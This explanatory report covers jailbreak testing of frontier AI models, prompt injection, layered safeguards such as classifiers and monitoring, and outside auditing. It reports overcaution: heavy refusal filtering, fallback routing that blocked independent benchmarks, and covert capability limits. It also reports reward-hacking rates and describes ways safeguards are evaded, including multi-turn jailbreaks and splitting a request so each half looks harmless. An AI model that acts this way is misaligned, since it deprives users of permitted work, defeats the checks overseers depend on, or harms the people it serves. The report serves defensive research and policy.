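| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | More than $14,200 |

That makes 448 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, 249 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and none for the other two. Many of these are variations on the same ideas, so Grok 4.5 has fewer than 448 separate flaws. The expert's attacks worked far more often than random ones, but mostly in the places where random attacks had already succeeded, and they revealed no new kinds of weakness.

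Errors by the automated judge cannot account for the gap. FAR.AI compared the judge with human labels on 600 answers and found that it wrongly flagged 2.3% of the failed attacks and missed 23.6% of the successful ones, so the true totals for Grok and Gemini may be higher. The human-labeled answers included 200 random ones from earlier Claude and GPT models. After a second review, none of these counted as a successful jailbreak, which suggests that missed jailbreaks don't explain the zeros.

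Results for a single model also varied by domain. Random search found no universal jailbreak in biology for any of the four models. Expert-built attacks included ten universal jailbreaks in biology for xAI's previous model, Grok 4.3, but none for Grok 4.5. In the other four domains, Grok 4.5 did about as badly as Grok 4.3 or worse. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) says that $58 was enough to develop an attack on Grok 4.5 that worked in every domain tested. This overstates the technical results, which include no universal jailbreak of Grok 4.5 in biology.

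FAR.AI calculated the $58 and $278 figures by dividing its spending by the number of jailbreaks it found. It also made a stricter estimate of the cost to an attacker who needs only one jailbreak but wants to be sure it works reliably. In the four domains where random search succeeded, that cost was $102 to $206 for Grok 4.5 and $307 to $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Both estimates assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's tools.

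The $14,200 figure is a statistical limit. If 1,000 random attacks all fail, the share that would succeed is probably below 0.3%. FAR.AI converted a limit of this kind into the amount an attacker should expect to spend. This estimate applies only to an attacker who searches the same collection of attacks in the same way. An attacker with a better idea might spend much less.

Timm and colleagues acknowledge the study's other main limits. They prepared every attack in advance and left out methods that adjust to the model's responses. Those methods tend to work better against strong safeguards but require more resources. The researchers checked whether answers were specific and relevant, but not whether they were correct. An attack that worked on 70% of requests in a domain would not appear in the table, so a model with a zero may still have given harmful answers.

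### Attackers who continue after a refusal

Prepared attacks leave out the follow-up messages that real attackers send. In May 2026, Cisco, which sells security products, compared single messages with longer conversations on 15 closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* reports that the company sent about 30,000 single prompts and nearly 7,000 multi-turn attacks.

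Jailbreaks succeeded more often in conversation than on single prompts against most models. The success rate rose from about 18% to 73% against Google's Gemini 3 Pro, and from roughly 3% to almost 25% against OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Anthropic's Claude models had the lowest rates on single prompts, in the low single digits, but these rose to between 11% and 16% in conversation. The highest rate was 88%, for xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast with its reasoning mode off. Turning that mode on cut the rate by about half, so two customers using the same model can have very different levels of protection.

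Amazon's models showed the opposite pattern. Jailbreaks succeeded fairly often against Nova 2 Lite with single prompts, where it ranked well below Claude, but only about 8% of the time in conversation, the lowest rate of all 15 models. A buyer who looked at only one of these tests could therefore rank the models very differently from a buyer who looked at the other.

Cisco's percentages are not comparable with FAR.AI's. Cisco's requests included hate speech, profanity and specialised advice, so many of its successful jailbreaks would matter far less than help with a chemical weapon. Cisco also has a commercial reason to stress the danger. This is more reason to doubt its warnings than its ranking of the models, since it tested models from five developers and some did fairly well.

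An earlier Cisco study of open-weight models, *Death by a Thousand Prompts* (Chang, Conley and colleagues, 2025), found weaknesses in all eight it tested. According to Help Net Security, attacks over several turns succeeded two to ten times as often as single prompts, and more than 90% of the time against Mistral Large-2. The worst closed model in the later study did almost as badly, so keeping the weights private does not by itself make a model resistant.

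### Experts with time and inside knowledge

AISI instead measures how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by FAR.AI, AISI's Xander Davies reported that this time had risen from ten minutes to seven hours for some models over six months. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, gives a similar ratio, a 40-fold difference for certain kinds of malicious request. The experts had still broken every system they tested.

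Davies also found that scores on capability benchmarks explained only about 10% of the variation in models' resistance to jailbreaks. He concluded that safeguards improve because companies invest in engineering, not because models become more intelligent. FAR.AI's results fit this view, since all four models it tested were flagships and two still failed hundreds of times.

The time needed to jailbreak models has not kept rising in more recent tests. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* adds that the jailbreak worked on all the malicious cyber requests OpenAI provided, including multi-step tasks. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem kept AISI from checking the final version. The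 drop from seven hours to six doesn't mean that safeguards have stopped improving, because the tests involved different models and attackers' skills also improve.

AISI next tested GPT-5.6 Sol over several rounds. AISI's blog has no separate report on these tests, so the public account is in OpenAI's system card. According to OpenAI, AISI found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round, often within hours. Some let the model carry out long tasks, such as finding vulnerabilities and developing exploits for them, apparently without making it less capable. OpenAI worked to reproduce and fix each reported jailbreak before the release, but AISI expects more red-teaming to find similar ones. OpenAI had little to gain from exaggerating these findings, but it decided how much detail to publish.

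FAR.AI found nothing in the same model for several reasons. AISI's experts could study each failure and adjust their next attempt, while FAR.AI sent attacks it had prepared beforehand. OpenAI also gave AISI information that ordinary attackers lack: the reasoning of the model that monitors conversations, the exact wording of that model's rules, and immediate notice of whether a classifier had flagged an attempt. FAR.AI ran its tests in the week of 13 July, after OpenAI had released the model and worked on fixes for the jailbreaks AISI had reported.

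FAR.AI also found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, but AISI found one in six hours. Together, the results suggest that someone who combines publicly known methods is unlikely to break OpenAI's recent models cheaply, but that skilled people with special access can break them within a working day. Nobody has published a measurement of how long a skilled criminal without that access would take, though this is probably the most useful number for judging the actual risk.

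OpenAI writes that some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model and that it aims to make them slow and difficult to find. Before releasing GPT-5.6, it searched for them automatically, using the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours (about 80 years) on a single A100, a common AI chip. With the safeguards on, the best jailbreak from this search at first let the model solve 10% of the cybersecurity tasks, but none after OpenAI's fixes.

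These measurements show that leading models' safeguards can fail, but some safeguards are weaker than others. Almost anyone could carry out an attack that costs $58, but not one that takes experts hours of work with inside information. The gap between developers in FAR.AI's study is far too large to be explained by doubts about the judge or a few ambiguous requests.

### Prompt injection and open models

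Prompt injection, a growing problem for agents, differs from jailbreaking in that the user is usually the victim rather than the person seeking the harmful result. Someone else hides instructions in a web page, an email or another source, and the model follows them while working for the user. Refusing harmful requests is not enough to prevent this, because the resulting action, such as forwarding a file, might be harmless if the user had asked for it.

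In December 2026, Gray Swan launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker, which compares models on 17 benchmarks of safety and behaviour. According to the news site iAfrica, which relied on TechCrunch's reporting, Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best on prompt injection, with attackers compromising it 2.3% of the time within 15 attacks. Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL did worst, at 94.3%.

If all 15 attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, those results would correspond to a success rate per attempt of about 0.2% for Gemini and 17% for Nemotron. Reporting only the first attempt would therefore make Nemotron look much safer than it is against an attacker who keeps trying.

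Models can get better at resisting prompt injections. On OpenAI's own test of known injections in search results and other tools, the share of attacks that failed rose from 42% for GPT-5.1 to 91% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Attackers will also use injections that the test doesn't contain.

In Gray Swan's results, open-weight models were generally more vulnerable to manipulation than closed ones. Some of the difference may arise because companies that publish weights have spent less on this problem, not because the weights are public. Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's chief scientist, argues that the model's own behaviour matters more when a company downloads it and runs it alone, because the company needs the model to be reasonably aligned by default.

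Some closed models did poorly on reward hacking, which the tracker also measures and in which a model exploits a loophole to get a good score without doing the task. Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, both closed, did this in 50.9% and 62.8% of cases, compared with 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra. A different Google model had the best result on another measure, so a single safety score for each company would hide the difference between Google's two models.

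Gray Swan says it pays for its public evaluations itself and controls the findings. It also developed 12 new benchmarks with Nvidia, a possible conflict of interest, though an Nvidia model came last on prompt injection.

### Rating a jailbreak by what it adds

Counting jailbreaks treats them as equally serious, but developers and researchers often disagree about how serious a particular one is. FAR.AI, which Gleave leads, tests models for many developers before release. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, he and his co-authors write that companies listen to FAR.AI's reports but dispute their severity. The company that assesses a report also has an incentive to play it down.

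The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, published a draft rating system in November 2026. It covers jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks and resembles the scores that security teams already use for software vulnerabilities. As Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* explains, a jailbreak receives four scores from 0 to 3:

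| Score | Meaning of 0 | Meaning of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | No better than existing models and tools | About as capable as the model without safeguards |
| Capability scope | Works for one specific action or target | Works for at least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack without a redesign |
| Ease of deployment | An expert has to guide it | A novice can use it with little effort |
| Ease of discovery | Requires a great deal of money, special access or unusual infrastructure | Anyone can look it up |

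The first two scores measure severity and the other two likelihood. The Forum combines them into a rating from low to critical, but the capability gain score limits how far the other scores can raise or lower the rating. This limit reflects the idea of marginal risk. If criminals can already hire a service to knock a website offline, a jailbreak that unlocks the same help adds almost no risk, however easy it is to use. Anthropic had proposed a similar scale in July, after the suspension of Fable 5.

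On this scale, AISI's jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 Sol would probably score high for capability gain, because they left the model's abilities intact, and low for ease of discovery, because experts with special access found them. FAR.AI's jailbreaks of Grok 4.5 were easy to find, but they cannot be scored reliably for capability gain, because FAR.AI did not check whether the answers were correct or better than what other sources offer. The much larger count for Grok is therefore evidence that its safeguards are weak, but it does not yet show how much harm those safeguards allow.

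The system is still a draft, and the Forum, which is accepting comments until 21 December, advises against relying on it before then. The Forum's founders also develop the models that the system would rate, so an independent assessor would make the scores more credible. A score of 0 means that a developer's ordinary policies and security procedures should deal with the flaw, not that the developer can ignore it.

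The Forum measures capability gain against whatever is available at the time, so the same jailbreak could score lower in two years than it does now. The rating also depends on other developers' safeguards, which differed widely in FAR.AI's tests. If an attacker can get the same help from a poorly defended model for under $300, a jailbreak of a well-defended model adds little and receives a low rating. That rating correctly measures what the second jailbreak adds, but one developer's weak safeguards would make everyone else's failures look minor, even though dangerous help had become easier to get.

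## Filters, monitoring and repair after release

AI developers do not expect any single safeguard to stop every jailbreak, so they layer several imperfect ones and repair them when an attack gets through. Engineers call this "defence in depth". OpenAI lists it among its core safety principles and describes it as stacking defences, as in aerospace and nuclear power, so that all of them would have to fail before an incident occurs. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) compares the layers to slices of Swiss cheese, where an accident happens only if the holes in every slice line up.

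### From a request to an account ban

Suppose a user of a closed model wants help with a chemical weapon and disguises his request as something harmless. An input classifier first scores how likely the request is to be harmful, and the service blocks any request that scores above a threshold the developer chose. A lower threshold stops more attackers but also blocks more legitimate questions from chemistry students.

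When a classifier flagged a request to Claude Fable 5, Anthropic sent it to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 instead of refusing it outright, and told the user. This happened in less than 5% of sessions on average, according to company figures reported by Help Net Security.

If the disguise gets past the input classifier, the request reaches the model, which may refuse because of its alignment training. If the model complies, an output classifier checks the answer while the model is writing it, because users see the text immediately and a check at the end would come too late. In Anthropic's first version, this classifier updated its score after every token, so the service could cut an answer off partway.

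Usage monitoring works more slowly and looks for patterns across many conversations, such as an account that keeps setting off the classifiers. Most attackers fail many times before they succeed, and each failure leaves a record. Staff can investigate the account, ban it and retrain the classifiers on whatever worked. For this monitoring, Anthropic began keeping Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days, which it says "carries real costs" with customers.

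Monitoring limits how long a jailbreak stays useful, but attackers keep any answers they have already copied. A banned user may also open another account or switch to another company's model.

### Anthropic's constitutional classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-documented filters of this kind. They are named after a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. The list permits explaining the properties of household chemicals, for example, and forbids explaining how to purify restricted ones. A model without safety training writes many requests and answers of both kinds. Software then translates, rewords and disguises them, and Anthropic trains the classifiers on the results. When a new danger appears, the company can change the list and generate new training data.

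Anthropic tested a prototype in a two-month bug bounty. It invited 405 people, about 183 of whom actively participated, and offered up to $15,000 for a single jailbreak that got detailed answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Sharma and colleagues estimate that the participants spent 4,720 hours on the task, with a plausible range of about 3,200 to 7,400. Participants submitted 113 reports, but none described a jailbreak that got answers to all ten questions with even half the detail an unprotected model would give.

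But the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, far too much for a commercial product. During the test, one reported attack seemed to have succeeded until Anthropic found a fault outside the classifiers. Its software had kept sending up to 128 tokens of an answer after the output classifier flagged it.

The researchers then built a more practical version and tested it with automated attacks aimed at chemical weapons information. Claude blocked 14% of the attacks with alignment training alone and more than 95% with the classifiers. Refusals of ordinary requests rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000, which is too few to rule out chance. The increase was more noticeable for questions about chemistry. Computing costs rose by 23.7%.

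Anthropic next let the public attack a protected model for a week in February 2025. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on the challenge, which had eight levels, each with one forbidden question. Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days. By the end of the seventh day, four participants had, one of them with a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic paid out $55,000.

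The challenge was easier in some ways than a real attack would be for a criminal. Participants learned from an automatic grader whether an answer was detailed enough, while a criminal might have to try the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left its classifiers unchanged all week, although in real use it could have updated them once it noticed an attack. But a criminal could take more than a week.

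### A cheaper second generation

Further testing showed that, because the classifiers examined the request and the answer separately, an attacker could arrange a harmful exchange in which each half looked harmless. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues therefore built an "exchange classifier", which checks the answer together with the request (*Constitutional Classifiers++*, 2026). Testers found fewer than half as many serious flaws per attempt as they had in the first generation, but the new classifier cost 50% more to run.

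To reduce computation, the system used a small classifier to check every exchange and pass only the suspicious ones, about 10%, to a better classifier. The final version replaced the small classifier with a probe, a simple formula that estimates harmfulness from the protected model's internal state. The model already computes that state, so the probe adds very little computation. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second classifier, and the system combined the two scores to make its decision.

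| System | Serious flaws found | Attempts | Flaws per million attempts | Ordinary traffic refused | Computing cost (first generation = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First generation | 13 | 695,000 | 19 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 9 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two stages | 5 | 569,000 | 9 | 0.036% | 28 |
| Two stages with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 5 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

A serious flaw here means a jailbreak that got reasonably detailed answers to more than five of eight test questions.

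The saving in computation is large. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the final system adds roughly 1% to the computation required. The gain in security is less certain because so few flaws were found. If the final system were no better than the first generation, and attempts were independent, 198,000 attempts would find 3.7 flaws on average, but would find one or none about 12% of the time. The first-generation system also protected a different model, though Cunningham and colleagues doubt that this mattered much.

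Anthropic also says that refusals of harmless requests fell by 87%, based on comparing the final system's rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% from the 2025 paper. But the first-generation system in the table refused only 0.073% of traffic, and compared with that, refusals fell by about a third. Both intermediate systems refused a smaller share of traffic than the final one. At 100 million requests a day, a rate of 0.05% would mean 50,000 refusals a day, though some of those requests may be harmful.

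Nobody found a universal jailbreak during 1,736 hours of attacks on the final system. Bounty participants had not found one for the two-stage system either, but outside experts later did, using automated tools and substantial effort. AISI's specialists also broke OpenAI's models, although FAR.AI's prepared attacks failed.

An attacker who gets past the filters may get worse answers from the model. Cunningham and colleagues tested two techniques of the kind that had defeated the first generation of filters. On a set of difficult science questions, one lowered Claude Opus 4's score from 74% to 32%, and the other lowered it to 49%. The researchers were worried by this difference because it suggests that attackers could find techniques that do less damage to the model's abilities.

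### Layers that fail together

Multiplying the miss rates of layered safeguards makes them look strongest. By this calculation, two layers that each miss 10% of attacks would together miss only 1%. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that the calculation needs correcting if the layers do not fail independently.

If the failures are correlated, the probability that both layers miss an attack is

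m₁m₂ + φ · √(m₁(1 − m₁) · m₂(1 − m₂)),

where m₁ and m₂ are the two miss rates and φ (phi) is the correlation between the failures. Independent layers have a φ of 0, and layers that always fail on the same attacks have a φ of 1. With miss rates of 10%, a φ of 0.30 raises the joint failure rate from 1% to 3.7%, and a φ of 0.75 raises it to almost 8%. The second layer then adds very little.

These two values of φ come from an earlier experiment, summarised in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026), with seven jailbreak defences around one open-weight model. The defences included text filters, a safety classifier and two probes. Failures were positively correlated in all 15 pairs that the researchers could measure, with φ between 0.30 and 0.75, so the layers failed together more often than multiplying their separate failure rates would predict.

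Most of the correlation disappeared when the researchers compared attacks of similar difficulty. To see how this can happen, suppose one attack in ten is hard to detect, and each of two layers misses 82% of the hard attacks and 2% of the easy ones. Each layer then misses 10% overall. Even if the layers fail independently within each group, 67% of the hard attacks and almost none of the easy ones get past both. That is about 6.8% of all attacks, nearly seven times the 1% that multiplying the overall rates would give. An attacker who learns which attacks are hard to detect and uses only those will get past both layers about two times in three.

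A developer can reduce the problem by choosing layers that work differently. Cunningham and colleagues found that two ordinary classifiers scored jailbreak attempts more similarly than a classifier and a probe did. Combining the probe with a classifier also stopped more attacks than combining two classifiers. But the researchers trained the probe on much the same examples as the classifiers, so a type of attack missing from those examples could get past both.

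Sharma and colleagues tested each layer of defence on a sample of queries from their bug bounty. The attack success rate was about 16% for a model with no safety training and 14% after alignment training. It fell to 2% with an input classifier and to 0.5% when they added an output classifier. The starting rate was low, probably because participants had changed the questions so much that even an unprotected model often didn't give the forbidden information. The output classifier stopped three quarters of the attacks that the input classifier had missed, but this doesn't show that the two fail independently, because the output classifier may stop a larger share of all attacks when used alone.

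The developers' estimates of real-world harm can rest on the same assumption of independence. Sharma and colleagues treat making a weapon as a series of steps and give the attacker a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each. If he needed detailed answers for ten steps, and each result was independent of the others, he would get all ten only 0.6% of the time. They call their model illustrative and acknowledge the assumption. But a jailbreak that works for one step may well work for the next, and an attacker may find a missing step in a textbook.

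### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic relied on layered safeguards when it released Fable 5. The company says it doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on them in the month before launch. It also set its classifiers to block far more borderline requests than in any earlier release. Fortune (2026) reported on launch day that Anthropic expected to block some harmless requests at first and was working on improvements.

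Users forced a first correction within days. Anthropic reversed hidden limits on what Claude Fable 5 could do after AI researchers and developers accused the company of "secret sabotage" (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*).

The larger dispute began on Thursday 11 June 2026, two days after the release. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called US officials that evening about the bypass its researchers had found. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the company was told in a 1 p.m. call to take down both models within 90 minutes, and was given no details of the threat.

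The export control directive arrived at 5:21 p.m. It barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, even those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. By about 10 p.m., Fable 5 was offline worldwide.

Anthropic replied that weaker models could do the same. In its tests, the open-weight Kimi K2.7 was among the models that matched Fable 5, and even the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 matched it on the exploit demonstration. Katie Moussouris, chief executive of the security firm Luta Security, read the Amazon report and told Axios that the researchers had asked questions that ordinary defenders would ask.

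A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had been "overly confident" and had dismissed the finding as isolated when it should have fixed the problem or paused access. An administration official said that other models were not national security threats because they did not reach the level of Mythos. Anthropic classed the bypass as minor, judging the risk by what the bypass had produced. The official was judging the risk by what the underlying model could do. On that view, a small gap in the safeguards of a very capable model is alarming even if only harmless material has come through so far.

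The government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day with the new classifier. *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic had agreed in exchange to look for security risks proactively, help develop standards for future models and report malicious activity to the government.

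The new classifier caused extra false alarms, and users had already complained about too many refusals before the shutdown, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban*. Heavy filtering also hinders outside testing. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that, before the shutdown, several independent organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some test prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8. On one test, ProgramBench, the fallback rate was 100%.

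Anthropic is the only source for much of this account, including the results with weaker models, the new classifier's block rate of over 99% against the Amazon technique, and the claim that the remaining cases reveal too little to help an attacker. It has not said how much false alarms increased. Anthropic also reports that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found both the old and the new safeguards "extraordinarily strong". *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) also cites Anthropic for the Center's verdict on the new safeguards.

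Others have offered some support. Moussouris agreed with Anthropic that the finding was minor, although she received the report from Anthropic. FAR.AI's own tests later found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5. The government's decision to lift the controls suggests that officials were satisfied, but it came with Anthropic's other commitments, so it doesn't show what they thought of the classifier alone.

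### Two readings of the shutdown

Anthropic concluded that no model could meet the standard the government seemed to be applying. It argued that if one narrow jailbreak were enough to recall a model, all leading developers would have to stop releasing new ones. AISI had broken every system it had tested by December 2025, which supports Anthropic's argument.

But it is not clear that the government was demanding a model without jailbreaks. The official who spoke to Axios said developers would have to take any model at or above Mythos's level to the administration, which would make sure national security agencies had prepared for it. One person familiar with the matter called this a "de-facto licensing regime". A company could meet that requirement with a model that still had jailbreaks.

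The opposite lesson is that a company's own assurance was not enough. Anthropic judged both the strength of its safeguards and the seriousness of the flaw in them, and it stood to lose money if either judgement was unfavourable. This is a problem even if Anthropic was right about the Amazon finding, because officials had no agreed scale for checking its opinion. The industry's draft rating system for jailbreaks came five months later.

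Outside testing had not settled the matter either. The US government had taken part in the tests before launch and, according to a source close to Anthropic, had not objected to the planned release. More testing might have found the bypass sooner, but the two sides would still have disagreed about how much it mattered. Requiring a model to have no jailbreaks would be unworkable, but the company selling it should not be the only one to decide which jailbreaks are minor.

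### Iterative deployment and its conditions

The new classifier was a repair after release, an approach OpenAI has adopted as a general principle. The company once expected artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can) to arrive in a single leap. On that view, developers should practice for the leap by treating each existing system with more caution than its abilities seem to require. OpenAI did this when it held back GPT-2, an early language model, for fear of misuse.

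OpenAI now expects AI to progress gradually, and it writes that in this "continuous world", "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". Gradual progress gives society time to adapt and lets developers learn from each system. Real use also reveals threats that laboratory tests miss.

OpenAI's sycophantic update to GPT-4o in April 2025 shows how a developer can repair a fault after release. According to OpenAI's review, the update did well in standard tests, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process and went ahead. Users soon complained publicly about the flattery. OpenAI withdrew the update and later said it would check for sycophancy before releases.

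The repair worked because three conditions held. First, someone noticed the error, since the flattery was visible in ordinary conversations and the people who saw it had no reason to hide it. A criminal with a working jailbreak has reason to keep it secret, so a developer has to rely on its own monitoring or on researchers who report what they find. If the monitoring depends on the same classifiers that the jailbreak has defeated, it may not detect the misuse.

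The harm also has to stay limited until the fix arrives. For many failures, total harm grows roughly in proportion to the time it takes to notice and repair the fault, so a fast response keeps it small. That was largely true of the sycophantic update, though withdrawing it could not undo bad decisions that flattered users had already made. A stolen database or a damaged power grid could do far more harm in the first hour.

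Finally, the fix has to reach every copy of the model. OpenAI ran GPT-4o on servers it controlled and could replace it for everyone, just as Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 within hours. A developer that has published a model's weights cannot replace or switch off the copies other people have downloaded.

### When the first failure is irreversible

Developers can learn from failures after release only if those failures are survivable. In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, thezvi accepts iterative deployment for current models, with proper precautions, but rejects OpenAI's assumption that progress will stay smooth. He thinks a new model could be different enough that earlier safeguards stop working. The same jump in ability could make their failure far more dangerous, so the two problems would probably occur together.

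If a release could cause an irreversible disaster, a long record of safe releases is weak evidence that the next one will be safe. If each release carries a 1% risk of such a disaster, the risk of at least one over 50 releases is about 39%. Lessons from the safe releases may not reduce the risk of later ones if the dangerous behaviour first appears above a certain level of ability.

Thezvi draws a different lesson from GPT-2. People had demanded that OpenAI release the full model openly and all at once, and the fears of misuse turned out to be unfounded. He argues that nobody could have known this beforehand, and that the purpose of a gradual release was to find out while OpenAI could still switch the model off. He thinks gradual release is a good policy only if developers also use it to decide when to stop. He would allow developers of closed models to move faster, because they have better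 options when something goes wrong.

Even switching off a closed model does not reverse all the effects of its release. Thezvi points out that ChatGPT's release set off a surge of investment in language models, which OpenAI could not have undone by withdrawing the chatbot. A release can also speed up competitors and get the whole industry used to releasing models as soon as they are ready.

OpenAI accepts part of the objection. It writes that AI failures could range up to "irrecoverable loss of human thriving" and that the risks of some future models may outweigh their benefits. In that case, it might test a model only in secure settings, limit it to trusted users, or release tools the model developed but not the model itself. Anthropic limited Mythos 5 to trusted users.

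People still disagree about whether milder failures will give warning of the worst ones. The July break-in at Hugging Face is evidence that some will, because the damage was limited and OpenAI changed its training and tests afterwards. Misuse may give no such warning. If someone used a model to make and release a contagious pathogen, the developer might learn of the jailbreak only from the outbreak, and banning the account or retraining the classifier would not stop the disease from spreading.

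## Outside testing of closed models

Amazon's researchers, FAR.AI and AISI all broke closed models without having the weights. But the developer decides how much of its system outsiders can see, and often which outsiders see it and what they may publish.

### What each kind of access reveals

In early 2024, most outside audits of leading models relied on black-box access, where auditors can only send prompts and read the answers. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) argued for two more kinds of access. White-box access lets auditors examine the calculations inside the model and train it further. Outside-the-box access gives them information about how the developer built and tested it. Since then, some developers have begun to let evaluators work inside the company.

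| Access | What testers can do | What they can find |
|---|---|---|
| Public service | Send prompts, as any customer can | Failures of the finished product |
| Model without its filters | Send prompts with the outer safeguards off | What the model can do, and whether it refuses by itself |
| Internals | Compute attacks from the model's own calculations, or retrain it | Rare failures and hidden abilities |
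| Development records | Read code, training data and internal test results | Causes of flaws, and gaps in the developer's tests |
| A place inside the company | Question employees and study unreleased models | Risks during development, and procedures that don't work |

Testers who can only send prompts can't tell which part of a system prevented a harmful response. If a chatbot refuses to help with a weapon, the model itself may have refused, or a filter may have blocked a request that the model might have answered.

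White-box access makes the search for failures more efficient. Software can calculate how a small change to a prompt would affect the answer, and so find attacks that a person would be unlikely to think of. Auditors can also fine-tune the model on a few examples to see whether this brings back harmful abilities that the developer trained it to suppress. The result shows what could happen if the model's weights leaked or the developer let customers fine-tune it.

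Casper and colleagues use sycophancy to show how a model's internals can provide a different kind of evidence. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model changes its answers to suit a user's politics. With black-box access, he can only compare the answers it gives to users who call themselves liberal or conservative. White-box access lets him check whether the model's internal state differs between the two groups. If no classifier could use that state to distinguish the groups, the model would have no basis for answering them differently. In practice, an auditor can try only some classifiers, and Casper and colleagues acknowledge that such methods are imperfect.

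Development records help auditors decide where to look. For example, if an unrepresentative group of people rated the training answers, an auditor can test for the biases that group is likely to have. Internal test results show what the developer has already tested.

Auditors still need to prompt the model, even when they have access to its records and internals. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit because it produces evidence about how the particular system behaves in practice. An auditor who has read only the documentation doesn't know whether the product works as described.

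Auditors can get all these kinds of access without the developer publishing the weights. Casper and colleagues describe an interface through which auditors run their analyses on the developer's servers but cannot copy the parameters. Designing such an interface is still a research problem, because auditors could reconstruct the parameters from some results. Auditors can also work in a secure room at the company, much as International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors visit nuclear sites. Confidentiality agreements, which financial auditors already sign, would add legal protection. Casper and colleagues think that with such measures, auditors need not pose a much greater risk of leaks than employees, whom competitors regularly try to hire.

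Even full access to a finished model can come too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that the problem behind the Hugging Face break-in arose well before outsiders usually test a model. Some risks also depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every internal use of a model, and outsiders can hardly check these by testing the model.

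### From finding a flaw to fixing it

Researchers who have no contract with a developer can test its public service, but they may have trouble reporting what they find. Longpre and Appel argue in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* that these researchers lack legal protection and an organised way to pass on their findings. As a result, many report nothing, while others tell only one developer about a flaw that several models share. Their piece summarises proposals from *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper that Longpre and Appel wrote with 32 others.

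*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, a 2024 proposal with Longpre as lead author, had already asked developers to offer good-faith testers two protections: a legal safe harbour, which is a commitment not to sue them, and a technical safe harbour, which is a commitment not to suspend their accounts. Researchers need the second because safety testing looks like misuse. To find out whether a model refuses to help with a weapon, someone has to ask it for that help, and a company that bans suspicious accounts may ban the researcher too. This protection is difficult for companies to offer because attackers can also claim to be doing research.

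The 2025 paper adds proposals for a standard form for reporting flaws, programmes that accept reports about more than security, and a Disclosure Coordination Center that would pass reports to everyone affected. To see what these would change, suppose a university researcher notices that a chatbot gives teenagers dangerous dieting advice in long conversations.

Today, she would first want to know how often this happens. But the terms of service may forbid automated data collection, so a large test could get her account closed or bring a legal threat. If the company's bug bounty covers only security flaws, she has to write to a general email address. Someone there may reproduce the problem and retrain the model. Even then, the makers of a tutoring app that runs on the same model might not hear about it, and two rival developers whose chatbots have the same flaw might not either. If nobody answers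 her, she can publish the finding or drop it.

Under the proposed scheme, the developer publishes rules for testers and promises not to take legal action against anyone who follows them. If a tester runs 500 conversations and finds dangerous advice in 60, her report names the system and the policy it broke, gives the times of the tests and the steps for reproducing the flaw, and states the failure rate of 12%. The center sends the report to the developer, its two rivals and the tutoring company, and each checks its own product. If the flaw is sensitive, the center also sets a publication date, which it can postpone if a developer needs more time to repair it. The tester can follow the developer's progress through its reporting system, and the public eventually learns of the flaw.

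The scheme would make it harder for a developer to overlook a flaw, but would not force the developer to fix it. The main pressure to fix flaws would be the prospect of publication, which a company that didn't mind bad publicity could ignore. The center would also hold details of unrepaired flaws, which attackers would want to steal.

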